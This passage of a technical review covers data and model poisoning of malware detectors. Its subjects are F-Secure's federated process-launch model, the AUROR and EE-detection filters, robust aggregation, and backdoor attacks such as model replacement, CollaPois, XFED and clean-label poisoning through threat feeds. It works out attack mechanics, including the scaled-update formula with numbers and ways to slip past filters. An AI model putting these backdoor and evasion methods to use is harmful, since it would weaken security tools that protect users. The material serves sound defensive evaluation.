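By the same arithmetic, one attacker is enough to corrupt a pair that no honest client has reported, because the attacker's number is the only one available. The study did not target such a pair, so the median's perfect result against a single attacker depends partly on which pairs the study chose.

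The threshold attack exploits this gap. Most of the pairs it adds appear only in the attacker's table, so the server has no counts from honest users to compare them with. None of the rules stopped the attack when a single attacker used it. The five target pairs ended in category 4 or 5 under every rule, and all five ended in category 4 under the median.

Similar weaknesses exist with other kinds of data. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) describes backdoors in neural networks that affect only inputs unlikely to appear in the training or test data. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) deals with private counting when fake users try to inflate the counts of chosen items. Its method prevents them from sending arbitrary numbers, but they can still follow the rules and report false data.

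### Honest machines that disagree

Robust aggregation can also damage a model that nobody is attacking. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which about half of the clients hold the value +1 and the rest hold −1. The average is close to 0, but the median is +1 or −1, so it represents only one group, and a single client can decide which.

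Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on images of handwritten digits with 20 honest clients. When the clients had similar data, the median gave 97.7% accuracy. When the clients' data differed (non-i.i.d.) and some digits were much rarer than others, the median's accuracy fell to 80.4%, while plain averaging still reached 98.8%. According to the researchers, such a low score means that the model had learned only the two or three most common digits.

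An attacker can exploit these differences without sending any update that looks false. In another of their experiments, five of 25 clients copied the updates of one honest client. With non-i.i.d. data, accuracy fell to 64% when the server combined updates by taking the median, compared with 93% for plain averaging. A filter that examines updates one by one can't detect the copies, because each is identical to an update from an honest client.

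Their remedy, bucketing, sorts the clients into random groups, averages the updates within each group and applies the robust rule to the group averages. These averages differ less than the individual updates, but one attacker affects a whole group, so with groups of three, the share of the rule's inputs that are poisoned can triple. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that such steps can reduce the share of attackers that a rule tolerates. Bucketing would also help little with a pair that only three machines in 3,149 report, because nearly every small group would still have a count of zero.

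The effect depends on the aggregation rule and the data. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) compared rules on small colour photographs in ten classes, with no attackers. In one variant of federated training on non-i.i.d. data, the median's accuracy was little better than the 10% expected from guessing, while the plain average and the trimmed mean both stayed around 80%.

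Marchal and colleagues measured how much each rule distorts their own model's results by applying it to clean tables. They compared the resulting categories with those from plain addition, for all pairs that either version put in category 1 or 2. The median shifted pairs by 0.92 categories on average, weight normalisation by 0.75, and the trimmed mean by 0.96 with 30% trimming and 1.13 with 50%. With the median and the 50% trimmed mean, some pairs shifted by as much as five categories. A highly suspicious pair could therefore drop from category 6 to category 1 even without an attack.

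These figures measure change. The researchers treated change as damage because F-Secure had already tuned and tested the version that uses addition. They did not count how many malicious launches each version would have caught, so the loss in detection is unknown.

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) also reports that the median performed poorly, this time in a shared anomaly detector for water systems. Attackers trained their updates on fabricated sensor readings. The median let all of the poisoned updates through, and the detector caught between 4.2 and 6.2 percentage points fewer of the targeted attacks. Krum, a rule that keeps only the one update closest to its neighbours, let none through, but detection still fell by 9.2 points under every attack because a single client's update is less useful than everyone's combined.

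### AUROR: splitting the clients into two groups

A filter decides which tables the server may use and leaves the aggregation rule unchanged. F-Secure's researchers ruled out two common types in advance. One type discards local models that lie far from the global one, but honest machines in this data differ too much for this to work. The other keeps a history of every client's contributions, which the researchers considered too resource-intensive for a model that the server rebuilds often from many tables.

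They chose AUROR as an existing method to compare with their own. Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *AUROR*, designed it for neural networks, and it works in four steps:

1. For each parameter, the server divides the clients' values into two clusters, so that similar values end up together.
2. If the centres of the two clusters are far enough apart, the server treats the parameter as a possible sign of poisoning. Otherwise it ignores the parameter.
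3. For each remaining parameter, it marks the clients in the smaller cluster as suspicious, on the assumption that most clients are honest.
4. It discards clients that it has marked too often. In the original tests, the limit was half of the remaining parameters.

Shen and colleagues tested AUROR with 30 users on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. When 10% to 30% of the users were malicious, AUROR identified all of them, and the final model lost at most three percentage points of accuracy. These conditions were fairly easy, because the attackers only mislabelled images and the digits came from MNIST, which Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) call intrinsically robust to poisoning in *Decoding FL Defenses*. Of the 50 defence papers they reviewed, about 30% used only MNIST and 40% used simplistic attacks.

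For launch tables, F-Secure adapted AUROR by replacing the neural network's parameters with 18 measurements of each table and discarding any client that fell into the smaller cluster on at least four of them. It treated all 18 measurements as possible signs of poisoning, which removed AUROR's second step, the check on the distance between the two clusters. Omitting this check may have added false alarms, because the clustering always produces two clusters, even when every client is honest. The results therefore apply more to this adaptation than to the original AUROR.

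### EE-detection: an ellipse around normal tables

F-Secure's own filter uses the same 18 measurements. Both attacks add launches that the current global model considers rare, so a poisoned table should contain an unusually large share of them. For each category from 2 to 10, the server calculates two features:

- the share of the client's launches that fall into this category
- the share that belongs to the most frequent single pair in this category

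The first feature is meant to reveal an attacker who adds small numbers of many pairs, and the second is meant to reveal one who raises the count of a single pair. Category 1 is left out because it contains only common launches.

The researchers poisoned 500 real tables to see how much the features would change. One version of the attack added 1,630 launches of a single pair in category 6. The most frequent pair in that category typically made up about 0.001% of all launches in the honest tables, but it made up between 1% and 10% in the poisoned ones.

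The filter, called EE-detection after the "elliptic envelope" it uses, learns from honest tables alone. With two features, each table would be a point on a flat chart, and the method would draw an ellipse around most of the points. With 18 features, the same idea applies in 18 dimensions. The distance of a table from the centre is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of the table's 18 values, μ is the centre of the honest tables, and S is a matrix that records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. With only one feature, d would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. The server discards any table whose distance exceeds a fixed limit.

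A setting called contamination determines that limit by fixing the share of training tables that the method treats as outliers. A value of 0.05 puts about 5% of them outside the ellipse, and 0.001 puts about 0.1% outside. The documentation for scikit-learn's *EllipticEnvelope*, a common implementation, describes a method for data that follow a bell curve. F-Secure's features can't follow one exactly, because they are shares that can't fall below zero and mostly lie close to it. The filter can still work if poisoned tables lie far enough from the rest. Later filters for neural networks, such as *GShield* (2025), also fit a bell curve to honest contributions.

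The researchers chose this method after a smaller test in April 2020. They trained three types of detector on 5,174 honest tables, then tested them on 500 other honest tables and 4,500 poisoned ones, made by applying each of nine attacks to those 500. All three could catch more than 99.9% of the poisoned tables while flagging less than 1% of the honest ones. The researchers dropped the isolation forest, which separates unusual points by random splits, because small changes in its settings had large effects. In one case, halving the contamination setting cut the poisoned tables it caught from 4,500 to 3,712. The one-class support vector machine, which also learns a boundary, did slightly better than the ellipse, but the researchers preferred the simpler method.

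### Catching poisoned tables

To test how well the filters detect a single attacker, the researchers poisoned 1,000 of the 3,149 tables with the same attack and counted how many each filter found. EE-detection found all 1,000 for each of the five target pairs under both attacks. AUROR found between 875 and 1,000 when the attack raised the pair's count, and between 664 and 963 when it moved the thresholds.

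A high average detection rate is not enough when the server simply adds the tables together, because one missed table can carry the whole attack. An attacker who controls several machines can also choose which one to use. For every target pair, AUROR missed some poisoned tables under at least one of the two attacks.

The test also gave AUROR an advantage it would not have against a real lone attacker. AUROR compares the tables with one another, so it can separate the poisoned ones more easily when they make up nearly a third of the total. EE-detection compares each table with a boundary it has already learned, so the number of attackers doesn't affect it.

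The next test was more realistic. The researchers divided the false launches for one pair among 5, 10, 20 or 50 clients, which makes each table look more normal. These are the numbers caught with 50 attackers:

| Target pair | AUROR | EE-detection |
|---|---|---|
| cmd.exe starts cabarc.exe | 47 | 49 |
| services.exe starts check_mk_agent.exe | 7 | 50 |
| KAPS.exe starts conhost.exe | 38 | 50 |
| Teams.exe starts OUTLOOK.EXE | 8 | 50 |
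| ngentask.exe starts WerFault.exe | 14 | 50 |

EE-detection also caught every poisoned table in the tests with 5, 10 and 20 attackers. It missed only one table in the whole series, and that miss would matter little because, as Patel points out, one client in 50 contributes only 2% of the false launches the attack needs.

Dividing the launches among attackers did not hide them because they still made up an abnormally large share of each attacker's total. The second pair in the table needed almost 16,000 launches, or about 317 from each of 50 clients. On a machine with 90,000 launches a day, that is about 0.35%, hundreds of times the typical share in honest tables.

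### The price of a sensitive filter

The tests of the count-raising attack, including all those with several attackers, used a sensitive version of EE-detection, with contamination set to 0.05. This version wrongly flagged 6.1% of the 18,736 tables that honest clients sent in the week of the tests. With contamination set to 0.001, the false positive rate was 0.1%. The researchers used this less sensitive version against the threshold attack, and EE-detection again caught every poisoned table.

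At a real product's scale of 40,000 tables a day, the sensitive version would discard about 2,400 honest tables daily and the stricter version about 40.

The study also reports precision, the share of discarded tables that were poisoned. It was about 85% for the sensitive version, but only because the researchers had poisoned 1,000 tables. The same version discarded 241 of the 3,149 tables in the clean set. If one table in a set like that were poisoned, fewer than one in 200 of the discarded tables would be the attacker's, so an analyst could not treat each discarded table as evidence of an attack.

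It is less clear how well the stricter version detects the count-raising attack. In the April test, it caught 4,477 of 4,500 poisoned tables (99.5%) and flagged one honest table in 500, but the published figures do not show which of the nine attacks produced the 23 misses. The filter probably catches most attacks of this kind with few false positives, but it got its perfect scores against them at the more sensitive setting.

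The false positive rate the study gives for AUROR, 0.3% on the 18,736 honest tables, is almost certainly wrong. AUROR discarded 568 of the 3,149 clean tables, or 18%. Its precision of about 70% in the tests with 1,000 poisoned tables also implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 400 of the 2,149 honest ones, again about 18%.

Even with these errors, both filters changed the clean model less than robust aggregation did. Pairs shifted by an average of 0.26 categories after AUROR discarded its 568 tables and 0.14 after EE-detection discarded its 241, compared with 0.92 under the median. Removing a table takes away only one machine's launches, whereas a new aggregation rule recalculates every count in the model.

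### Three months on 40,000 machines

From 5 July to 5 October 2020, F-Secure ran EE-detection in an experimental version of its training system, which received more than 40,000 tables a day. The researchers had trained the filter at the stricter setting on over 250,000 tables from June. They did not retrain it during the run, although the server rebuilt the launch model daily.

The filter discarded about 20 to 80 tables each day, or 0.05% to 0.2% of the total. These contained 0.02% to 0.15% of all launches, so they came from slightly less active machines than average. The daily figures varied more in July, perhaps because of holidays, but showed no upward trend. A filter that works for months without retraining costs less to run and gives attackers fewer chances to poison its training data.

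Most of the discarded tables came from clients that the filter flagged only once. A few dozen clients, however, had between 10 and 45 tables rejected. The researchers examined 20 of these:

- five were servers that repeated maintenance tasks
- four ran rare but legitimate software that started many programs
- three had only just installed the monitoring software
- three were installing or updating programs, or fixing problems
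- two were undergoing penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a company's own systems
- one belonged to someone doing unusual work, such as analysing malware
- one kept starting the same program because of a fault
- one showed nothing unusual

Marchal and colleagues argue that removing some of these tables improves the model even though nobody was trying to poison it. A penetration tester's machine performs real attacks, and including its launches would teach the model that they are ordinary. But if the filter keeps excluding the servers, the shared model never learns what is normal for a server and may raise more false alarms there. The researchers suggest lists of exceptions or separate models for such machines.

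The run measured false positives and stability at a realistic scale. It provides little evidence about detection, because the researchers knew of no poisoning during those months and inserted none.

### An attacker who prepares for the filter

EE-detection had a large advantage in its tests because the researchers used the same two attacks that they had chosen its features to reveal. They hoped the filter would also catch unfamiliar attacks, since it learns only from honest tables. But the features still reflect the attacks they knew about, and none of their simulated attackers changed a table to get past the filter.

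Research on other models suggests that defences may fail against attackers who plan for them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) argue that filters often succeed because they are tested against attacks that don't take them into account. Their three attacks, designed with filters in mind, evaded several common types, including ones that measure a point's distance from the centre of its class. In *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) still considered it unclear whether any existing defence would withstand a strong attacker who adapts to it. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) presents further attacks tailored to defences that discard outliers.

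None of these attacks targeted a table of launch counts, so they do not prove that EE-detection would fail. To stay inside the ellipse, an attacker would have to keep the shares of rare launches small, and would probably need more machines or a target that requires fewer launches. A filter can therefore make an attack harder even when it does not detect the attack.

AUROR's original tests show that limited poisoning can still go undetected. When Shen and colleagues had six of 30 users mislabel 14% of their training images, AUROR detected none of them, and the poisoned model misread the chosen digit as the attackers wanted in 34% of cases. When the six mislabelled 20% of their images, that rate rose to 45%, but AUROR detected them all. Shen and colleagues regarded 34% as a failure for the attacker, though someone who can try an intrusion repeatedly might accept those odds.

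More experiments of the same kind would not settle whether the server can pick out poisoned local models. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* argues that tests cannot establish a security guarantee, because security concerns what an attacker could do as well as what happens on average. The paper instead derives mathematical limits on slow poisoning. EE-detection has no published limit of this type, such as the largest number of false launches a given number of clients could send without being discarded.

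The filter also depends on the model it protects, because it uses the global model's categories to decide which launches are rare. If an attacker moved a pair to category 1, that pair would no longer count towards any of the 18 features. If the server used the latest global model for this step, the attacker could then keep reporting the same false launches with less risk of detection. The study did not test what happens after a first poisoned table gets past the filter.

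## Do malware classifiers trained by federated learning resist poisoning?

F-Secure's shared model was a table of counts, so its server could at least detect which launches a client reported unusually often. Most research on federated malware detection uses neural networks. An update to a neural network is a long list of small changes to parameters, and usually no entry stands for a particular program or behaviour. The server can measure an update's size and its distance from other updates, but these measurements don't show how the new model will classify a given file.

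In the larger experiments on malware data, classifiers trained by federated learning mostly kept their accuracy when few clients were malicious and the attackers aimed only to degrade the model in general. But none of the malware experiments described below tested a backdoor. In research on images and short texts, attackers have planted backdoors by controlling as few as 0.5% of the clients.

### Flipping labels

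Label flipping is a form of data poisoning in which the attacker swaps the examples' labels without changing the examples themselves. *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) describes three versions. Labelling malicious data as harmless should make the detector miss attacks, labelling harmless data as malicious should make it raise constant false alarms, and swapping every label should reduce its accuracy to zero.

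An attacker can sometimes poison a client's training data without controlling the client. Bi and colleagues give the example of a spam message that a phone's owner doesn't recognise as spam, so it enters the local training data labelled as legitimate. But the attacker can't stop the same phone from collecting other messages with correct labels. Falsifying all of a client's data requires full control of the client, and an attacker with that control would do better to edit the model update directly.

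Honest clients limit the damage from poisoning. If 5% of clients swap all their labels and every client has similar data, 95% of the labels for any common kind of file are still correct. This protection is weaker for kinds of files that few honest clients have.

### Planting a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, the attacker chooses a trigger, a pattern that ordinary files rarely contain, such as an unusual combination of features. The compromised clients add the trigger to malicious examples, label them harmless, and keep the correct labels on everything else.

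Honest clients have few or no files with the trigger, so their updates do little to correct the error. Similarly, few honest machines had data on the rare program pairs in F-Secure's tables.

A backdoor can also keep working after the attack stops. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared backdoor attacks and defences under common conditions, and the results discussed here are from image data. In one test on small colour photographs with plain averaging, the backdoor still worked more than half the time for 263 of the 300 rounds after the attackers stopped. Unlike F-Secure's table, which the server rebuilds from recent data, a federated neural network starts each round from the previous global model and so carries over its errors.

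### Replacing the global model in one round

An attacker who can edit updates may not need to build up a backdoor gradually. In a model replacement attack, the attacker trains a complete backdoored model and scales up the update to offset the server's averaging.

Let G be the current global model, n the number of clients in a round, all with equal weight, and η the server's step size. To turn the global model into a backdoored model X, the attacker submits the local model

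L = G + (n/η)(X − G)

The server subtracts G and multiplies the difference by η/n, which leaves X − G. The new global model is therefore X plus the honest clients' contributions, which tend to be small when training is nearly complete. If X also performs well on ordinary files, honest clients' updates will probably change it little in later rounds.

Suppose 100 clients take part, η is 1, and one parameter has the value 0.50. The attacker wants to lower it to 0.20, a change of −0.30. Submitted unscaled, this change would move the average by only −0.003. The attacker multiplies it by 100 and submits 0.50 + 100 × (−0.30) = −29.5. If we ignore the honest contributions, the server changes the parameter by −30/100 = −0.30, and it becomes 0.20. If η were 0.1, the attacker would have to multiply the change by 1,000.

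The server can blunt this attack by limiting the size of updates, even if it cannot tell which clients are malicious. It calculates the length of each update Δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and shrinks any update longer than a limit S:

Δ′ = Δ × min(1, S/‖Δ‖)

With a limit of 0.30, the server shrinks the attacker's change of −30 to −0.30. Averaging then moves the parameter only from 0.50 to 0.497. The attacker would have to take part in about 100 rounds to reach 0.20, and honest clients might push the parameter back in the meantime.

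Dao and colleagues tested such a limit against attackers who enlarged their updates in a single round. The limit reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.4% with plain averaging to 0.0% on the colour photographs, and from 87.6% to 0.5% on images of handwritten characters.

The limit was much less effective against attackers who sent updates of ordinary size over 300 rounds. These attackers controlled 10% of the clients and took part whenever the server selected them. A backdoor with a fixed trigger worked on 58.2% of the photographs with plain averaging and on 48.9% with the limit. The trimmed mean, which removes the highest and lowest values before averaging, stopped the single-round attack, but the backdoor worked on 82.6% of the photographs in the slower attack.

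Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, had the opposite problem. It held the slow attack to 5.1% but let the single-round attack reach 75.8%, because the attackers' enlarged updates were close to one another and Krum tended to choose one of them. A vendor that tests a rule against only one of these attacks could easily misjudge how well it resists the other.

### Experiments on malware data

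Rey et al. and Bi et al. both tested malware classifiers. So did *Assessing the Effect of Model Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, a 2024 Qatar University study by Nawshin, Arnal et al. *Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils*, by Augello, De Paola and Lo Re, presented a defence called Fed-RoSeC in 2026. Some of these studies report the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct.

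| Study and data | Clients | Attack | Aggregation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rey and colleagues, traffic from connected devices | 8, of which 1 malicious | Scaled updates | Average | Model gives the same verdict on everything |
| Rey and colleagues, same data | 8, of which 3 malicious | All labels flipped | Median | Average F1 score of about 14% |
| Bi and colleagues, 8,510 Android apps | 200, of which 5% malicious | All labels flipped | Average | Accuracy falls by 0.06 percentage points |
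| Bi and colleagues, same data | 200, of which 1% malicious | Edited updates | Average | Accuracy falls by at most 0.9 points |
| Nawshin and colleagues, 13,927 Android apps | 100, of which 5% to 50% malicious | Edited updates | Average | Accuracy of 91% with 5% malicious, 80% with 50% |
| Augello and colleagues, 78,137 Android apps | 100, with up to 80% of labels wrong | All labels flipped | Filtering and relabelling | Better F1 score than plain averaging at high corruption |

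The small federation in the 2021 study was easy to break. Each client had the traffic of one device, such as a doorbell or security camera, recorded before and after infection with the botnet malware Mirai or BASHLITE. In one attack, the malicious client tried to set every parameter of the global model to zero, which amounts to model replacement with X = 0. With eight clients, the formula gives G + 8 × (0 − G) = −7G, which matches the factor of −7 by which Rey and colleagues multiplied the global model.

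Taking the median helped against such scaled updates but was unreliable. With one attacker flipping labels, the F1 score averaged 90%, but at least one of the 45 runs ended at 0%. Plain averaging resisted label flipping better than the robust rules, possibly because every client had data from a different device and robust rules can perform badly on such non-i.i.d. data.

Bi and colleagues' results look much better, partly because they assumed far fewer attackers. Their often-quoted maximum loss of 0.14 points under practical data poisoning was for detecting SMS spam, while the loss for detecting Android malware was 0.06 points.

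When malicious clients flipped all their labels, the gap between spam and malware detection grew with the share of malicious clients. With 20% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by 9.7 percentage points for spam and 2.0 for malware. With 40%, it fell by 98.6 points for spam, so the model got almost every message wrong, and by 8.0 for malware. When those 40% flipped only a quarter of their labels, accuracy fell by 0.8 points for spam and 1.2 for malware.

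Robust aggregation lowered the malware classifier's accuracy more than a small label-flipping attack did. Without attackers, the classifier reached 98.49% accuracy with plain averaging, 97.74% with Multi-Krum, which keeps several mutually similar updates, and 97.34% with the trimmed mean. The two robust rules therefore lowered accuracy by 0.75 and 1.15 points, compared with the 0.06 points lost when 5% of clients flipped their labels. Robust rules were more useful against heavier label flipping. With 30% of clients malicious, the trimmed mean reduced the accuracy loss from 3.3 points to 0.9.

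In the Qatar University experiment, accuracy fell gradually as the share of malicious clients rose. The malicious clients reversed and enlarged the parameters in one layer of the neural network and added random noise to the others. Accuracy was 70% when they attacked the second layer and between 84% and 88% when they attacked any of the other four. Nawshin and colleagues don't give an exact accuracy for the model without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall at 5% malicious clients came from poisoning. They also didn't test any defence.

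### The result with 80% of the data corrupted

Fed-RoSeC appears to contradict the usual assumption that most clients must be honest. It works as follows:

1. All clients train together for a number of rounds.
2. The server compares every pair of updates and groups clients whose updates have similar relationships to the rest. With 100 clients, it forms ten groups.
3. It decides which groups are honest from the overall distribution of distances, on the assumption that honest clients' updates vary more than those of attackers who all flip their labels.
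4. The honest clients continue training. Clients under suspicion use the resulting model to find examples that are probably mislabelled, and correct them.
5. Clients whose data now seem clean rejoin the training. Those that still have too many errors replace all their labels with the model's predictions.

Augello and colleagues trained on apps from before 2016 and tested on later ones, which is more realistic than mixing old and new apps at random. In three examples with 20%, 55% and 76% of the labels wrong, their method, Fed-RoSeC, reduced the share of wrong labels to below 10%. FedCorr, an earlier method for correcting labels, made the labels less accurate when most were already wrong. At 80% corruption, only FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients that send similar updates, did about as well as Fed-RoSeC. At lower levels of corruption, FoolsGold did worst of all the methods.

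The 80% figure covers both attackers' labels and honest mistakes. In one test, 70% of clients were malicious and another 10% were honest but had 60% of their labels wrong, so 76% of all labels were wrong. The attackers were also easy to group, because they all flipped every label. An attacker who planted a backdoor and kept the other labels correct would produce a different pattern, which the study did not test.

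A more serious limitation is that suspected clients correct their labels on their own machines. Augello and colleagues assume that attackers can falsify labels but cannot alter the parameters they send. An attacker with full control of a machine could skip the correction, or flip the labels again before rejoining training. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can handle mislabelled data, but much weaker evidence that it would stop such an attacker.

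### What overall accuracy leaves out

Bi and colleagues tested on about 851 apps, 10% of their total. Each wrong verdict lowers accuracy by 0.12 points, so the 0.06-point loss equals half an extra wrong verdict on average. About half of the test apps were harmless, too few to measure a false positive rate of one in 100,000, the rate Kaspersky chose for its 2021 test. A loss too small to notice in this experiment could still cause many false alarms in a large product.

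The choice of apps may also have made the task easier. All the malware dated from 2010 to 2012, while the harmless apps came from later years. The classifier may have learned partly to tell old apps from new ones, a clear distinction that could be hard to disrupt by flipping a few labels.

Even a much larger test set could miss a backdoor unless it contained malware with the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Researchers can measure how well their own backdoors work, but Bi and colleagues chose to study general damage instead.

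Averages over clients can also hide harm. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a backdoor worked against each honest client. In one test on handwritten characters, it worked 98% of the time for the worst-affected 1% of clients and 32% of the time for the least-affected half. Clients whose data most resembled the attackers' were at greatest risk.

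Lai and colleagues did not test this on malware. If malware classifiers behave the same way, a company whose software resembles that on the attackers' machines could be at high risk even though the average risk across all customers looks acceptable.

### How many clients could an attacker control?

The assumed share of malicious clients varies widely between studies. Bi and colleagues consider up to 5% realistic for data poisoning and 1% for edited updates. Dao and colleagues assume 10%, Rey and colleagues go up to 37.5%, and Augello and colleagues use 70% in some tests.

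*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2022) questioned whether poisoning threatens federated learning systems in actual use. Lai and colleagues report that it found such systems fairly resilient to the attacks known at the time, even with lightweight defences. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) cites the same research group's argument that coordinating many compromised clients takes too many resources and is too easy to detect. It also cites earlier work estimating that a successful attack must control around 20% of clients, or 200,000 devices in a system with a million clients.

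These objections are strongest for attacks on overall accuracy, which have to outweigh honest training on ordinary files. A backdoor can require a far smaller share of clients. Marchal and colleagues considered it realistic for an attacker to control a few dozen clients in F-Secure's system. In a fleet of 40,000 machines, 40 clients would be 0.1%.

### A backdoor with half a percent of the clients

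Lai and colleagues' attack, CollaPois, works with shares of this size. The attacker first trains one backdoored model X and gives it to every compromised client. Whenever the server selects one of them, it sends

Δ = ψ × (X − G)

where ψ is a random number slightly below 1. Model replacement enlarges the difference between X and G, but CollaPois slightly reduces it, and the attacker can also cap the update's length to match honest ones. A limit on update size therefore has little to remove. The compromised clients all push the global model towards X. Honest updates point in many directions, because honest clients have different data, and partly cancel one another.

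The researchers tested the attack on handwritten characters from 3,400 clients and short Twitter messages from 5,600 clients. With 0.5% of clients compromised, the attack created a backdoor that worked more than 70% of the time for 15% of the honest clients, despite robust training methods. In the Twitter test, 28 clients were compromised. The server selected each client with a probability of 1% per round, so at least one of them took part in only about one round in four.

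Defences stopped the backdoor only by making the classifier much less accurate on ordinary data. With 1% of clients compromised, the backdoor still succeeded up to 91.6% of the time against a defence that limited the size of updates and added random noise. Krum and a defence that reverses parameter changes supported by too few clients were more effective, but they reduced accuracy by about 25% and 62% on average, respectively.

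Lai and colleagues also derive a formula for the minimum share of compromised clients that can move the global model towards X in one round:

|C|/|N| ≥ (2 − σ² − μ²) / (a + b + 2 − σ² − μ²)

Here |C| is the number of compromised clients and |N| is the total number of clients. The angle between honest updates and the attack's direction has mean μ and standard deviation σ, both in radians, and ψ ranges from a to b. A larger angle means that honest clients' data differ more and that fewer attackers are needed.

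The formula approximates the cosine of each angle β as 1 − β²/2, which becomes inaccurate at large angles. If every angle is 80 degrees and ψ lies between 0.9 and 1, the formula gives a minimum share of 2.6%, while the exact cosine gives 15%. The calculation also assumes a worst case in which all honest updates oppose the attack. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula of how few clients an attack needs.

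The experiments on handwriting and tweets also weaken the claim that a federated system is safe when only a small share of its participants are attackers. But the results may not carry over to malware, because a malware file has to keep working after the attacker adds a trigger, while an image can have a few pixels changed without breaking.

Published attacks can also look stronger than they are. Dao and colleagues found an error in the code of A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger for the model, and fixing the error made the attack much less effective. Another attack, which divides a trigger among several clients, did poorly when the server selected clients at random.

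Even a correctly measured success rate can include successes that don't come from poisoning. IBA, another attack that optimises its trigger, made the model misclassify up to 60% of the photographs before the attackers had poisoned anything. Those successes are evasion, because the trigger exploits errors the model already makes.

### Attackers that do not communicate

XFED does not require infected devices to coordinate. In Mouri and colleagues' scenario, malware infects many devices and contains everything it needs to corrupt the training. On each device, it computes an honest update and then shifts it in a chosen direction. It uses the sequence of global models the device has received to estimate how far it can shift the update. The devices do not exchange information or contact a control server during training, so defenders have no such traffic to detect.

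Mouri and colleagues report that XFED bypassed eight defences in tests on six benchmark datasets and did more damage than six earlier attacks. The objection that attackers would have to coordinate in every round doesn't apply to XFED, but they would still have to infect the devices. XFED is also designed to lower overall accuracy, so its success provides little evidence about backdoors.

The scenario is harder to carry out against an antimalware product, because the attacker must get malware past the product on customers' machines before corrupting the training there. An attacker who can do this on a large scale may gain little from lowering the detector's accuracy, although a backdoor could help the next piece of malware evade detection.

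Fake clients avoid this problem. Mouri and colleagues note that earlier attacks use emulators or virtual machines to create many participants cheaply, although the server may detect them if it verifies its clients. Anyone can install a consumer antivirus product, so the share of malicious clients depends partly on how strictly the vendor checks new installations, and no single figure, such as 1% or 20%, fits every product.

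### Checking updates against the vendor's own data

A filter such as GShield (2025), which learns what honest contributions look like, has to separate honest clients with unusual data from attackers who imitate them. Lai and colleagues designed the CollaPois attack to make this difficult. In their tests, malicious and honest updates showed no statistically significant difference, and an ordinary outlier rule would have discarded only 3.5% of malicious updates.

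Filters work better with more information about the attack. The best filter Dao and colleagues tested on the colour photographs was a version of Multi-Krum that was given the number of malicious updates in each round. It found 83% of the updates carrying a fixed-trigger backdoor and reduced the backdoor's success rate to 12%. A real server would not have the number of malicious updates, and the same filter did not stop IBA at all.

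The server could also compare users' updates with one it trains itself on trusted data. Mouri and colleagues acknowledge that such data can help against poisoning but object that federated learning is meant to keep data off the server. This objection matters less for an antimalware vendor, which already has large labelled collections and would not need customers' private files for the comparison.

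But a vendor's collection may not match what its customers have. Bi and colleagues trained a classifier centrally on an older public collection of Android malware. It reached 98.7% accuracy on test apps from that collection but only 68.7% on the apps in their main experiment, where it missed 61% of the malware. A server that relied on such a model to judge updates might reject updates from honest clients because they had seen newer malware. The vendor's collection probably wouldn't contain the attacker's trigger, so a backdoored update could still look normal.

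## Can attackers poison the cloud's training set with uploaded files?

Even a vendor that never trains models on users' machines needs training files, and many of these come from strangers. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that good detection requires tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes companies' in-house programs and many versions of popular products. Security companies therefore take files from threat feeds, which collect and share files that users submit. The best known is VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file and see the verdicts of dozens of antivirus engines.

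An attacker can upload files too, but has less control than a malicious client in federated learning. An uploaded file is one example among millions, and the vendor computes its features and trains the model. The vendor also keeps the file and can examine or remove it later.

### Who decides the label

Threat feeds usually label a file by combining the verdicts of several antivirus engines. In EMBER, a public collection of measurements from about a million Windows programs, each file labelled malicious had been flagged by at least 40 engines. To get working malware into the training set labelled as harmless, an attacker would have to get it past nearly all the engines, and would then have little need for a backdoor.

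Researchers therefore mostly study clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned files really are harmless and the label "harmless" is correct.

Attackers can sometimes cause the opposite error, getting harmless files labeled as malicious. In 2026, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues described label spoofing, in which an attacker adds small malicious patterns to harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines flag the apps. A classifier trained on those verdicts learns the engines' mistake. This can produce false alarms, but it does not directly help malware avoid detection.

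### How correctly labelled files create a backdoor

As with a backdoor in federated learning, the attacker chooses a pattern of feature values, but here adds it to harmless programs without changing what they do. The engines label these programs harmless, and the vendor's next model may learn to treat the pattern as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then adds the same pattern to malware.

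An example with invented numbers shows why rare patterns work best. Suppose a pattern occurs in 20 harmless and 20 malicious training files, so it is no evidence either way. The attacker uploads 1,000 harmless files that have it. Now 1,020 of the 1,040 files with the pattern are harmless, or 98%. If the pattern had already occurred in 50,000 files of each kind, the same upload would raise the harmless share from 50% to only 50.5%.

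A real classifier weighs many features together. If a poisoned file already looks harmless in every other respect, the model can classify it correctly without using the pattern, so it may learn little from the file. Harmless files that resemble malware make better poison because the pattern is then the easiest way for the model to classify them correctly.

### Choosing the pattern with explanation methods

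Severi and colleagues chose their patterns with SHAP, a method for explaining a model's verdicts. It divides the score of a file among the file's features:

score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

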